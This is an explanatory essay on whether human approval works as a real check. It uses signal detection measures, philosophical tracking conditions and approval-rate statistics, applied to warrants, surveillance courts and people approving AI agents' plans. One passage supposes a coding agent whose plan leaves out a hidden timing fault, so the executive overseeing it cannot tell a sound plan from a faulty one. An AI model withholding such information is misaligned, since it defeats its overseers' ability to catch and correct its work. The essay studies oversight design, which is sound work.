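# Counterfactual sensitivity as a test of whether human approval is meaningful or rubber-stamping

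## Approvals, rejections and the four possible outcomes

An approver, whether a person or an institution, has counterfactual sensitivity if they would have rejected a proposal had it been bad. Their approval rate, which is the share of all proposals they accept, does not show whether they were checking. Suppose two approvers each receive the same 100 proposals and approve 98 of them. The first reads every proposal closely and rejects two that should not go ahead. The second reads none and rejects every fiftieth proposal to give the appearance of checking. If those two are the only bad proposals and are placed at random in the batch, there is a 96% chance that the second approver accepts both.

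A proposal here is anything that one party, the proposer, submits for a yes or no before it goes ahead, such as a police officer's application for a search warrant, a manuscript sent to a journal, or an AI system's plan for a piece of work. An approval step adds a second judgement, which is useful because the approver does not share the proposer's hurry or stake in the result. The U.S. Supreme Court gave this reason for warrants in *United States v. Leon* (1984). Drawing on its earlier rulings, it called the "detached scrutiny of a neutral magistrate" a more reliable safeguard than the hurried judgement of an officer busy catching criminals. It also said that the magistrate must not serve "merely as a rubber stamp for the police".

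"Rubber stamp" has several meanings, and an approver can fit one without fitting the others. Merriam-Webster's entry *rubber-stamp* defines the verb as approving "as a matter of routine or at the command of another", and the noun can also mean an official body with little power. Another dictionary's entry, *rubber stamp*, defines it as approving "automatically or without consideration". A parliament under a dictator might study each bill carefully and dislike half of them, but the bills would become law anyway. That parliament lacks an effective veto, meaning that its rejection would not have stopped the proposal. An approver who has full power to refuse but never opens the file has an effective veto but approves without consideration.

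Here, rubber-stamping means approving in a way that does not depend on whether the proposal is good or bad. The definition does not depend on effort. Someone who spends an hour on each proposal is still rubber-stamping if they cannot tell good from bad, and a ten-second approval is not rubber-stamping if the person would have stopped at a bad proposal. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates power from judgement in a similar way for people who oversee AI systems. To intervene, an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise that something is wrong and the control to do something about it.

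Whether human approval is meaningful can have legal consequences. Under draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), a decision about a person counts as solely automated when it has no meaningful human involvement. If the decision is also significant, the organisation has to put extra safeguards in place. So someone has to work out whether a person's involvement was meaningful, not just whether a person was involved.

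### Four outcomes and three rates

A proposal is either good or bad, and the approver either accepts or rejects it, which makes four possible outcomes. The table shows them for an invented approver who has handled 1,000 proposals.

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good proposals | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Bad proposals | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| All proposals | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

A proposal is "bad" here if the approver ought to reject it under whatever standard applies, regardless of how things turn out. A warrant application with solid grounds is a good proposal even if the police then search the house and find nothing.

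Three rates summarize the table. The share of bad proposals, b, is the fraction of all proposals that should be rejected, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. The catch rate, c, is the fraction of bad proposals that the approver rejects, here 30 out of 100, or 30%. The false-rejection rate, f, is the fraction of good proposals that the approver rejects, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. The rate b describes the proposals submitted, while c and f describe how the approver responds to them.

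These rates are easy to confuse because they have different denominators. This approver catches 30% of the bad proposals, while 40% of the rejections (30 out of 75) are correct. Of the approved proposals, 7.6% (70 out of 925) are bad, compared with 10% without review. Whether that improvement is worth 45 wrongly rejected proposals depends on how much harm a bad proposal does and how much a good one is worth, which the table doesn't show.

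An office that only logs decisions would know just the bottom row. To fill in the two rows above it, someone must determine which proposals were bad, including those the approver accepted.

### Discrimination and readiness to reject

The catch rate and the false-rejection rate tend to rise and fall together, because a stricter approver stops more good proposals as well as more bad ones. A higher catch rate could therefore come from better judgement or only from greater strictness. Signal detection theory is a standard way to tell these apart. It applies wherever someone must sort cases into two kinds on uncertain evidence, and Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give jury verdicts, medical diagnosis and factory inspection as examples.

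Applied to approvals, the theory is that every proposal arouses some suspicion in the approver. Bad proposals arouse more on average, but the amount varies, so some good proposals look suspicious and some bad ones look fine. The approver rejects any proposal that arouses suspicion above a certain threshold. In the simplest version, suspicion follows a bell curve for good proposals and a second bell curve for bad ones, and the second has the same spread but a higher average.

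Two numbers then describe the approver. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. It measures how well the approver tells bad proposals from good ones, whatever their general toughness. The criterion is the position of the threshold, counted from the midpoint between the two averages. It measures readiness to reject, meaning how much suspicion the approver needs before saying no. Both numbers follow from the two rates:

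d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-rejection rate)

criterion = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false-rejection rate)]

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the average, that has that proportion of the area to its left. Half the area lies below the average, so z(50%) is 0. Similarly, 5% of the area lies more than 1.64 standard deviations below the average, so z(5%) is −1.64, and z(30%) is −0.52.

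For the approver in the table, d′ is −0.52 − (−1.64), or about 1.12, and the criterion is −½ × (−0.52 − 1.64), or about 1.08. On the bell curves, the threshold sits 1.64 standard deviations above the average good proposal, because 5% of good proposals exceed it. It sits 0.52 above the average bad proposal, because 30% of bad proposals exceed it. The two averages are therefore 1.12 apart. Their midpoint is 0.56 above the good average, so the threshold is 1.08 above the midpoint.

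The signs can confuse. In signal detection theory "yes" means "the signal is there", and in a review the signal is a flaw, so the theory's "yes" is the approver's "no". A positive criterion means that the approver leans towards approving, and the higher it is, the less ready they are to reject. (Textbooks also write the criterion as c, the letter that here stands for the catch rate.)

If this approver's manager asks for more rejections and the threshold drops to the midpoint, where the criterion is 0, the catch rate rises from 30% to about 71% and the false-rejection rate rises from 5% to about 29%. On the 1,000 proposals in the table, the approver would stop 71 bad ones instead of 30, but would also reject about 259 good ones instead of 45. d′ is still 1.12, so the approver is no better at telling good proposals from bad. If the manager instead supplies better information, which raises d′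 to 2, and the false-rejection rate stays at 5%, the catch rate rises from 30% to about 64% and the approver rejects no more good proposals than before.

To improve a review, one needs to know which of the two numbers needs to change. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This usually happens because the inspectors' criterion changes, and the remedies for that would fail if the inspectors had instead become worse at seeing faults.

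When an approver rejects good and bad proposals at the same rate, d′ is 0. This is true of an approver who rejects 5% of each, with a criterion of 1.64, and of one who rejects half of each, with a criterion of 0. Flipping a coin would produce the same rejection rates as the second approver, even though proposers may find that approver strict. Neither approver's decisions depend on quality, so both are rubber-stamping by definition, although the phrase is a little odd for someone who rejects half of all proposals.

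These measures rest on assumptions that may not hold for a real approver. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that d′ is independent of the criterion only if both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. Equal width is the more doubtful assumption, and testing it requires graded answers from the approver, such as a suspicion score from 1 to 6, instead of yes-or-no decisions.

Zero counts also cause problems, and they are common among approvers who seldom reject anything. If an approver has never rejected a good proposal, the false-rejection rate is 0 and its z is minus infinity. A common correction is to add 0.5 to each count of rejections and 1 to each total before calculating the rates. With 3 of 10 bad proposals rejected and 0 of 90 good ones, the adjusted rates are 3.5 out of 11 and 0.5 out of 91, and d′ is about 2.1. Much of that value comes from the correction, so it is only a rough estimate.

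The word "sensitivity" can also cause confusion, because it has two other established meanings. In medicine and statistics, it usually means the catch rate, which for a medical test is the fraction of sick people whom the test correctly flags. Stanislaw and Todorov, like many psychologists, use it for discrimination, the quantity that d′ measures. Counterfactual sensitivity is different from both. It concerns what an approver would have done with a proposal if it had been bad, whereas a catch rate is a frequency across many bad proposals.

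### Approving an AI system's plan

In plan approval, a person accepts or rejects a course of action that an AI agent proposes before it acts. AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks by browsing the web, running code or changing files. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that works this way. The user types a task, and the agent writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps, and nothing runs until the user accepts the plan. The designers chose ordinary language over computer programs, which would have given the agent more flexibility but been harder for users to understand.

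In one of their examples, a user asks the agent to buy a charger for a Surface laptop, and a reasonable plan would be to look on Amazon. If the user knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells the charger, such a step lets them correct the plan before the agent spends time on it.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent in "plan mode" reads files and runs commands to explore, then presents a plan. Normally it cannot edit the user's source code until the user approves the plan. The user can send the plan back for more work, approve it and review each edit, or approve it and switch to "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. If the user chooses auto mode, approving the plan may be the last decision a person makes before the work is finished. In the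 tool's "Manual" mode, the user receives approval requests for single actions, including most file edits, shell commands and uses of the network.

The charger example works because the user knows something relevant that the agent does not. Often the agent knows something the user does not. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) describes a chief executive with no technical training who supervises a coding agent. The agent proposes to rewrite the company's login module in a more modern style. It has inspected the code, which she cannot do, and found a hidden timing fault that the rewrite will expose, causing occasional login failures under heavy traffic. Until customers complain, she knows only what the agent tells her about the code.

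Even a full and accurate list of steps may not be enough for a person to judge an agent's action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed may lie outside the action itself, for instance in what the agent did earlier.

Courts face a similar problem with warrants. In *Leon*, the U.S. Supreme Court required warrant applications to give the magistrate enough information to judge the grounds for a search, because approval "cannot be a mere ratification of the bare conclusions of others". It also allowed courts to question an approved warrant when the officer's sworn statement was knowingly or recklessly false, since a magistrate who reads only the statement may have no way to detect the falsehood.

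If the agent's explanation leaves out the timing fault, it reads just as it would if the code were sound. The executive can't tell the two cases apart however long she studies the plan, so her sensitivity to faults of that kind, which signal detection theory calls d′, is 0. If she becomes stricter, she will reject more sound plans and more of these faulty ones in equal proportion. She may still be quite good at catching other kinds of bad plan, such as one that rewrites the wrong module or starts in the busiest week of the year.

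## What counterfactual sensitivity requires

The executive with the coding agent would have approved the rewrite with or without the hidden fault. This claim is about something that did not happen, so it needs careful wording. In a simpler case, a finance manager approves a good order for fifty laptops. Whether her approval worked as a check depends on three conditions.

1. Counterfactual sensitivity: had the order been bad, she would have rejected it.
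2. Adherence: had the order been good, she would have approved it.
3. Effective veto: had she rejected the order, it would not have gone ahead.

Sending an order back for changes counts as rejecting it, since the version she saw does not go ahead. Adherence requires more than her approval of this good order, because it also covers good orders that differ slightly from it. If she would have turned down the same laptops on a Friday afternoon, she approved them partly by luck.

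### Where the conditions come from

Sensitivity and adherence come from the theory of knowledge. The American philosopher Robert Nozick argued that a true belief must vary with the facts to count as knowledge. That means the person would not hold the belief if it were false, and would hold it if it were true. Such a belief "tracks" the truth, as he put it in *Knowledge and Scepticism* (Nozick, 1988), which abridges his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*. In *The resilience of sensitivity*, Becker and Black find earlier versions of the idea in work by Fred Dretske (1971) and Alvin Goldman (1976).

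Counterfactual sensitivity requires more than being right, as one of Nozick's examples shows. Nozick has good evidence that a colleague in his office owns a Ford. The colleague doesn't own one, but a stranger there does. Nozick's belief that someone in the office owns a Ford is true and well supported, but he would have held it even if nobody there owned one. Similarly, a loan officer might approve a loan because of a forged payslip, when the applicant can repay it anyway from an inheritance she doesn't know about. Her decision is correct, but she would have made the same one if the applicant had been penniless.

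Another example, which Nozick took from Gilbert Harman, shows what adherence adds. Newspapers report that a dictator is dead, then falsely deny it, and everyone who sees the denial believes it. One man misses the denial and still believes the truth. Nozick says the man does not know that the dictator is dead, because he would have given up the belief if he had opened a later edition. An approver is in the same position if she passes a good proposal only because a baseless complaint about it never reached her.

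"Had it been bad" covers only some of the imaginable cases in which the proposal is bad. On a common reading, these are the cases most like the actual one. Nozick uses this reading as an illustration without committing himself to it.

The test also has to keep the approver's method the same. In Nozick's example, a grandmother sees that her grandson is well. If he had been ill, his parents would have hidden it and told her he was fine, and she would have believed them. She still knows he is well, because she can tell by looking. Comesaña's *Sosa on Safety and Epistemic Frankfurt Cases* states the revised condition: if the fact were otherwise, the person would not believe it *on the same basis*. For the finance manager, the basis is reading the order. If the order had been bad, the buyer might have sent it to a laxer colleague instead. The manager's own reading may still be sensitive, even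 though the company's procedure could let a bad order through.

However, someone can believe that a proposal is bad and still approve it. The theory of moral responsibility addresses this gap between belief and action. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, Fischer and Ravizza argue that people are responsible for what they do when the process behind the action is their own and responds to reasons. *A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008) explains that, in this theory, responding to reasons has two parts: receptivity, the ability to recognise a reason against acting, and reactivity, the ability to act on that reason. An approver who spots the flaw but signs because her boss is waiting is receptive but not reactive. She might benefit from protection from her boss, but not from better training.

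The process need not always respond to good reasons, since no careful person manages that, but responding in a single imaginable case is too little. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* recounts Fischer and Ravizza's "problem of strange patterns", in which a shoplifter passes this single-case test but, intuitively, this does not make him responsible. In Todd and Tognazzini's illustration, a concert-goer sees that $5 million is too much for a ticket but not that $6 million is. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require receptivity in a range of cases that form an understandable pattern.

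For reactivity, they require only one case, on the ground that someone who can act on any reason can act on all of them. Several critics reject this. Even if the requirement suits a theory of blame, it is too weak for approvals. A reviewer who would defy her boss only over a plan that would kill someone meets it, yet she may still sign every ruinous contract he gives her. Her ability to refuse may be enough to blame her for signing, but her review works as a check only if she would have refused.

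*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) joined these two lines of thought. It dealt with weapons that select their own targets, over which many governments had agreed that humans should keep "meaningful control" without agreeing what that was. Its tracking condition requires the whole arrangement of people and machines to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts. Having a person present does not ensure this, since the person's job might be to press a button by reflex when a light comes on. But the reasons can be those of designers or legislators instead of the operator's, so a system could meet the condition with no approver at all. The condition is therefore a poor test of whether a particular person is checking.

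The effective veto is a matter of control, and nothing in Nozick's account corresponds to it, since a belief can track the truth perfectly without changing anything. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot in practice exercise independent judgement. One remedy they propose is to examine past cases and ask whether the reviewers could have altered the outcome.

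### Hard cases

The table applies the conditions to six approvers. The answers suppose that each uses their own usual method.

| Approver | Would reject if bad | Would approve if good | Rejection would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rejects at random | Only by chance | Only by chance | Yes |
| Catches typing errors but not harm | Depends on the flaw | Yes | Yes |
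| Has a file that would look identical if the proposal were bad | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judges well, but a superior overrules every refusal | Yes | Yes | No |
| Approves unread, with a watchful standby | No | Yes | Yes |

Adherence is on the list because of approvers who refuse everything. They never let a bad proposal through, so they would rank highest if sensitivity were the only requirement, even though a ban would have the same effect and cost less.

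An approver who catches typing errors but not harm is a version of a case that Todd and Tognazzini raise against Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility. In their case, Tony can see that hurting people is a reason not to slap them, except when the person is you. Because he responds to reasons in a broad and mostly sensible pattern, the theory implies that he is responsible for slapping you, although he could not have recognised the one reason that counted. The problem remains when they change the case so that he cannot recognise a whole type of reason, such as pain. They prefer to fix this by also requiring that the person be able to recognise the reason actually present. Similarly, a description of an approver as "sensitive" is incomplete unless it specifies what the approver is sensitive to. A single grade covering both spelling and danger would mislead if the approver could recognise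 only spelling errors.

The approver with the identical file has the same problem as the executive who could not see the timing fault. If she refuses more such files, she gains sensitivity but loses adherence. Nozick begins with an extreme case of this problem, in which a person floats in a tank while psychologists produce the person's experiences by stimulating the brain. In everyday cases, the proposer only has to leave something out, as happened in applications to the U.S. Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The solution is to get the approver different evidence.

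If a superior overrules every refusal, the approver can no more stop an action than a parliament can under a dictator. In milder cases, whether the approver has an effective veto depends on what counts as the action going ahead. A journal editor who rejects a manuscript can keep it out of that journal but can't stop the author from publishing it elsewhere.

The standby takes longer to explain. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, imagined a man called Black who wants Jones to do a certain thing. Black waits, and will step in only if he sees that Jones is about to decide otherwise. Jones decides to do it for reasons of his own, so Black never moves. Jones could not have done anything else, yet Frankfurt thought him fully responsible, because Black played no part in what happened. (Nozick, Frankfurt notes, had come up with a similar example in lectures.)

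Suppose the finance manager approves orders without reading them, but a supervisor watches her screen and would make her press "reject" if she were about to let a bad one through. Had this order been bad, she would have rejected it, but only because of the supervisor. The company is well protected while he is watching, yet she satisfies the sensitivity condition as worded without checking anything. We can fix this by applying the condition to her own process. Approving orders unread would have let the bad one through, so she fails the revised test.

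The same repair works in the other direction. Comesaña discusses Linda Zagzebski's story of an expert taster who correctly identifies a 1994 Château Margaux. A device in her head would have made her believe this whatever was in the glass, but it didn't activate because she reached the answer herself. She still knows the wine is a '94, because she used her palate and her palate is good.

A supervisor who is more like Black will force the order through if she refuses. She reads the order, finds it sound and approves it. By Frankfurt's reasoning, she is responsible for approving it and can take the credit. But her reading protected nobody, because she has no effective veto.

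### Which bad proposals count

A laptop order can be bad in many ways. The quantity could be wrong, the price could be twice what it should be, or the supplier could be the buyer's brother. To choose among such possibilities, Nozick counts one as relevant if it would or might have been the case had the belief been false. Suppose someone driving through the countryside sees a real barn. If the region is full of papier-mâché imitations, he does not know that the barn is real, because had it not been, it might well have been an imitation. If the imitations are all in another country, they are not relevant.

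Whether an approval is counterfactually sensitive depends partly on the proposer. A careless buyer's bad order would have had a visibly wrong quantity, while a dishonest buyer's would have had a padded price and two fake quotes to support it. A manager who reads both buyers' orders with equal care may be sensitive to the first buyer's bad orders but not the second's. Counterfactual sensitivity is therefore a relation between an approver, a proposer and the file that passes between them, and an approver can lose it without changing, for example when a new proposer arrives.

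The rule has a drawback when some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose an AI agent's bad plans usually waste an hour, but very occasionally one would delete a customer database. A person who catches the plans that waste time but misses the deletions passes Nozick's test, because wasted time is the most likely fault. Yet preventing deletions may be the whole reason for asking a person. It seems better to choose the bad proposals by what the review is for, and to include rare ones if they are grave enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly let the setting determine which reasons are relevant and how much response is sufficient. They would expect a robot in healthcare to respond more to signs of distress than one in a shop.

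Once someone has fixed a set of bad proposals, the conditional becomes something to measure. Present the approver with proposals from the set and count the rejections. If the set contains several kinds of flaw, the catch rate is

c = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

where each w is the share of the set that has a given kind of flaw and each r is the chance that the approver rejects a proposal of that kind. The false-rejection rate f does the same for adherence: an approver who refuses everything has c = 100% and also f = 100%.

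Replacing "would have rejected" with a frequency has some support in philosophy. In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) define a belief as sensitive if the person would "most probably" not have held it had it been false. They include "most probably" because even reliable sources sometimes fail, and a situation in which a newspaper misprints a number may differ very little from one in which it prints the number correctly.

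But the result depends heavily on the weights. A hypothetical approver might reject 95% of proposals with clerical errors, 50% of those with missing information and 5% of those that would cause serious harm.

| Make-up of the bad proposals | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| 80% clerical, 15% missing information, 5% harmful | 84% |
| One third of each | 50% |
| All harmful | 5% |

All three figures correctly describe the same person. A catch rate gives very little information without a description of the set it was measured on, and separate rates for each kind of flaw are much more informative than the average.

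Even with separate rates, a rate of 84% over many proposals does not show whether the approver would have stopped this one. Whoever builds the test set can include only the flaws and forms of flaws they have thought of, and a real proposer may have gone wrong in a different way. An approver who suspects a test may also read more closely than usual, in which case the test measures a different method from the one she ordinarily uses, the same problem as in the grandmother case.

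An approver can also do well on a narrow set of proposals by using the wrong skill. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. An approver who rejects anything badly written would do equally well if careless writing and careless thinking go together in the set. Adding well-written bad proposals and badly written good ones exposes this.

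### The argument that approval needs sensitivity

The case for treating counterfactual sensitivity as necessary has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Approval is meaningful only if it works as a check on proposals.
2. It works as a check only if it holds back bad proposals more than good ones.
3. It does that only if the approver is more likely to reject a proposal when the proposal is bad, and a rejection would stop it.
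4. So approval is meaningful only if the approver has some counterfactual sensitivity and an effective veto.

The second premise rules out the approver who rejects at random. The conclusion requires only "some" sensitivity, so an approver who catches 6% of bad proposals and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones just qualifies, though few people would call that approval meaningful. How much more sensitivity they would want depends on how much harm a missed bad proposal does, which the argument doesn't specify.

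Sensitivity is not sufficient for meaningful approval, since an approver who refuses everything has it, and so does one whose superior ignores her. An approver who meets all three conditions may still be applying a bad standard. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept the same consequence for control. A commander who knowingly uses an unsuitable weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over that weapon, and is culpable for that reason.

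### Approval for other purposes

One can reject the first premise because approval has uses other than checking, such as settling who will answer for the decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven remark that someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin. An approver who signs without reading is in much the same position. Their "tracing" condition serves this purpose by requiring that at least one person involved be able to understand what the system can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

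Blaming an approver who signed a file without reading it makes sense because she could have read it and would have learned something from it. Her fault traces back to the choice not to look, as a drunk driver's traces back to the drinking. If the file would have looked the same whether or not approval was warranted, she had no such choice, and her signature only identifies someone to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that assigning legal responsibility to people who lack the relevant kind of control may be unfair and hard to enforce in court. They also want tracing to identify people who are able and motivated to prevent the harm, not just someone to blame for it.

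Consent is a harder case. A patient agrees to an operation with a 1% risk of a serious complication, and would also have agreed at 3%. Nobody thinks this makes her consent worthless, and she would be entitled to give it even if her friends thought the operation foolish. A person who consents is exercising authority over her own affairs, and she does not have to detect anything to do so.

"Bad" here means bad by the patient's own standard, which partly answers the objection. If she would knowingly accept a 3% risk, she has no reason to reject an operation that carries one, and accepting it does not show a lack of sensitivity. The test is whether she would have refused an operation she did not want. Someone who would have signed any form fails that test, and we tend to think less of such consent even where it is legally binding. The objection still has force for people deciding about their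 own lives and money. A user who tells an AI agent to spend £40 of the user's own money is giving permission, and may reasonably not care to check. A magistrate or a safety reviewer does not have that freedom, because the interests at stake belong to other people.

The third premise faces a different challenge, which is that review may work before it happens. If proposers expect someone to read their proposals, they may hold the bad ones back, and then even a sleepy approver has done some good. A small model shows how far this goes. Suppose a proposer knows that a proposal is bad, gains G if it passes and loses L if the approver rejects it. Submitting it pays when

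(1 − c)G > cL

With a catch rate of 5%, the loss has to be more than 19 times the gain before the proposer gives up, and with a catch rate of zero, no penalty is large enough. So deterrence can work with very little sensitivity, but it needs some if the proposer knows how the approver works. Enoch and colleagues reach a related conclusion about courts. They doubt that knowledge should matter to the law for its own sake, and defend courts' suspicion of purely statistical evidence by the incentives that suspicion creates. Those incentives depend on the same sort of counterfactual, because a penalty that would fall on a person whatever they did gives them no reason to behave well.

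An approver who reads nothing can still deter people from submitting bad proposals, as long as they believe the proposals are read. That belief will last only until someone submits a bad proposal and gets it approved. Deterrence also does not prevent mistakes the proposer has not noticed, and catching those is among the best reasons for asking a second person to look.

### Safety instead of sensitivity

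According to Comesaña, most philosophers gave up sensitivity as a requirement for knowledge, and a sensitivity test for human approval has to answer their objections. Sosa (2005) gives the best-known one in *Dreams and Skeptics*. He drops a bag of rubbish down the chute of his high-rise and takes the lift. He surely knows that the bag is now in the basement. But he would have believed this even if the bag had snagged on the way down, which almost never happens, so his belief is insensitive even though it is knowledge.

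Sosa proposed a condition he called safety: the person would not *easily* have held the belief without its being true. Bags hardly ever snag, so the belief about the bag is safe. By analogy, an approval would be safe if the approver would not easily have approved something bad. In one respect this is a more sensible demand, because a person deciding whether to rely on an approved proposal wants to know how likely it is to be bad, and does not much care how the approver would have handled a different one.

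As a test of the approver, though, safety gives the credit to the wrong party. In terms of rates, sensitivity concerns the fraction of bad proposals that the approver passes, 1 − c. The nearest equivalent of safety concerns the fraction of passed proposals that are bad:

b(1 − c) / [b(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

Suppose one manager approves every order without reading it, and 1 in 1,000 of the orders she receives is bad, so 0.1% of her approvals are bad. A second manager receives orders of which 10% are bad. He catches 90% of those and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones, so about 1.2% of his approvals are bad. Judged by safety, the manager who never reads is about twelve times better. If each received the other's orders, 10% of her approvals would be bad and hardly any of his would be.

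Enoch and colleagues describe two cases that parallel the two managers. In one, you believe that your lottery ticket lost because the odds were a million to one against it. In the other, you believe it because you checked the numbers in the newspaper, where the chance of a mistake is also one in a million. Most people say that you know the ticket lost only in the second case. If the ticket had won, you would almost certainly have learned it from the newspaper, but the odds would have been the same. Approving an order because this buyer's orders are nearly always fine is like relying on the odds. It can be a reasonable policy, and may be the right one where reading the orders isn't worth the time, but the approval then adds no evidence beyond the buyer's record.

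According to Comesaña, Sosa later stopped treating safety as necessary for knowledge, partly because of a case in which a joker controls a display. You see a red surface in normal light, but the joker could just as easily have shown you a white surface under red light, which would have looked the same. Sosa says you plausibly do know that the surface is red, because your eyes worked properly on what was there. In the same sense, an approver who reads an honest file with real skill might know that a proposal is good, even if the proposer could just as easily have sent a convincing fake. But she would also have approved the fake, so protection from that proposer requires more than knowledge.

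## What an approval rate can and cannot show

The figure that most offices can easily produce is the approval rate, or its complement, the rejection rate r. Every rejection falls on either a bad proposal or a good one, so

r = bc + (1 − b)f

where b is the share of bad proposals, c the catch rate and f the false-rejection rate. For the approver in the earlier table, this is 10% × 30% + 90% × 5%, or 7.5%.

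Nobody can reverse this calculation, because one known number cannot determine three unknown ones. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo each reject 2% of the proposals they receive.

| Approver | Share of bad proposals (b) | Catch rate (c) | False-rejection rate (f) | Rejection rate (r) | Bad share of approved proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2% | 100% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Ben | 20% | 10% | 0% | 2% | 18.4% |
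| Cleo | 20% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 20% |

Ada seldom receives a bad proposal, and she rejects it when she does. Ben receives ten times as many bad proposals as Ada and approves nine in ten of them. Cleo rejects 2% of proposals at random, so her rejection rate would be the same whatever she received.

The last column, b(1 − c)/(1 − r), is the share of approved items that are bad. Ben approves 98% of the items he receives. Bad items that he approves make up 18% of what he receives, so 18/98, or 18.4%, of his approvals are bad. With no review, the figure would have been 20%, so his work makes little difference.

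An auditor who read only the rejected proposals would rate Ben as highly as Ada, because all of his rejections are correct and his mistakes are all among the proposals he approved. A rejection quota wouldn't help much either. If their manager required a 4% rejection rate, Cleo could meet it right away without reviewing proposals any more carefully.

### What one more number adds

The rejection rate becomes more useful if someone knows the share of bad proposals from another source, such as an independent inspection of a random sample before review. An approver cannot have caught more bad proposals than the total number rejected, so bc is at most r, and

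c ≤ r/b

If 10% of proposals are bad and the approver rejects 2% of all proposals, the approver catches at most 20% of the bad ones, and reaches 20% only if every rejection is correct. If half the rejected proposals were good, the approver catches 10% of the bad ones.

The same two numbers limit how much the review can have helped. At best, the approver rejects 2 bad proposals out of every 100, which leaves 8 bad ones among the 98 approved, or 8.2%. At worst, the approver rejects 2 good proposals, and 10.2% of the approved ones are bad, slightly more than the 10% with no review.

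A strict approver does not necessarily catch bad proposals. Someone who rejects 40% of proposals when 10% are bad might have caught all the bad ones or none of them. A high rejection rate guarantees that the approver caught at least one bad proposal only when rejections outnumber good proposals.

Rearranging the inequality gives b ≤ r/c. This bound shows what a confident defence of a high approval rate assumes. Suppose an office approves 99.9% of proposals and its director says that it catches nine in ten of the bad ones. Together, these figures imply that at most 1 proposal in 900 is bad. That may well be true, but it is a claim about the proposers, and the approval rate is not evidence for it.

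Another way in is to have independent experts re-read a random sample of the approved proposals. Call the share they find to be bad q. The missed bad proposals are then q(1 − r) of the total, and the caught ones are at most r, so

c ≤ r / [r + q(1 − r)]

If reviewers reject 0.1% of proposals and 5% of the proposals they approve are bad, the catch rate is at most about 2%. Calculating this limit doesn't require knowing b, but it does require a trustworthy judgement of which approved proposals were bad, which is often the part that takes the most work.

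If an approver never rejects anything, r is 0, so bc is 0. Either no bad proposals arrive or the approver catches none of them, and the record looks the same in both cases. A short record can also contain no rejections by chance. If 5% of proposals are bad, and the approver catches half of those and never rejects a good one, there is a 28% chance that the first 50 proposals are all approved. Over 500 proposals, the chance is close to zero.

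### Selection before review

The best-known defence of a very high approval rate is about b. The U.S. Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on government requests for surveillance in intelligence cases, denied 11 of 33,900 requests between 1979 and 2012, and critics called it a rubber stamp. Clarke (2014) replied in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* that the requests reaching the court are not a random sample of those that agencies would like to make.

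1. A request costs time, money and reputation. Lawyers find it embarrassing to lose, especially in front of judges they will meet again.
2. A refused request gains the agency nothing. The court hears only from the government, so there is no opponent with whom to settle for half.
3. The agency can usually predict the answer, having made tens of thousands of requests already.
4. Where it can't, the court helps. Its staff lawyers analyse the application, the judge forms a preliminary view, and the staff pass that view on before the government submits a final version.
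5. Agencies therefore have little reason to file requests that would lose, and the court approves nearly everything it formally decides.

Selection before review occurs when a proposer withholds weak proposals, expecting them to be rejected. It lowers b, so even a strict approver can have a very low rejection rate.

The fourth step does more of the work than it might seem. Let G be what the agency gains from an approval, K the cost of applying, L the embarrassment of a refusal and p the chance of success. Filing pays when

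pG > K + (1 − p)L

If the burden of applying is a tenth of the benefit of approval and refusals cause no embarrassment, the agency should file any request with more than a 10% chance of approval. If a refusal hurts four times as much as an approval helps, the agency should still file any request with more than an 82% chance. Requests with chances between 82% and 100% would produce many refusals. Clarke similarly argues that an agency would be willing to submit requests that were good but not excellent, and that these would lower the approval rate. He attributes the near-100% rate to the preliminary view, from which the agency learns either how to make a good request excellent or that it should give up.

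When a judge can object to draft requests before they are filed, the official approval rate leaves out part of the selection. Imagine 1,000 draft requests, of which 100 are bad. The judge objects to 90 of the bad ones, and the agency withdraws 60 and repairs 30. It then files 940 final requests, 10 of them bad, and the judge approves them all. The approval rate is 100%, and the judge's catch rate for bad requests is zero among final requests but 90% among drafts. The 90% figure is the right one for this judge because sending a proposal back for changes counts as rejecting it, but it can be calculated only if someone keeps the drafts.

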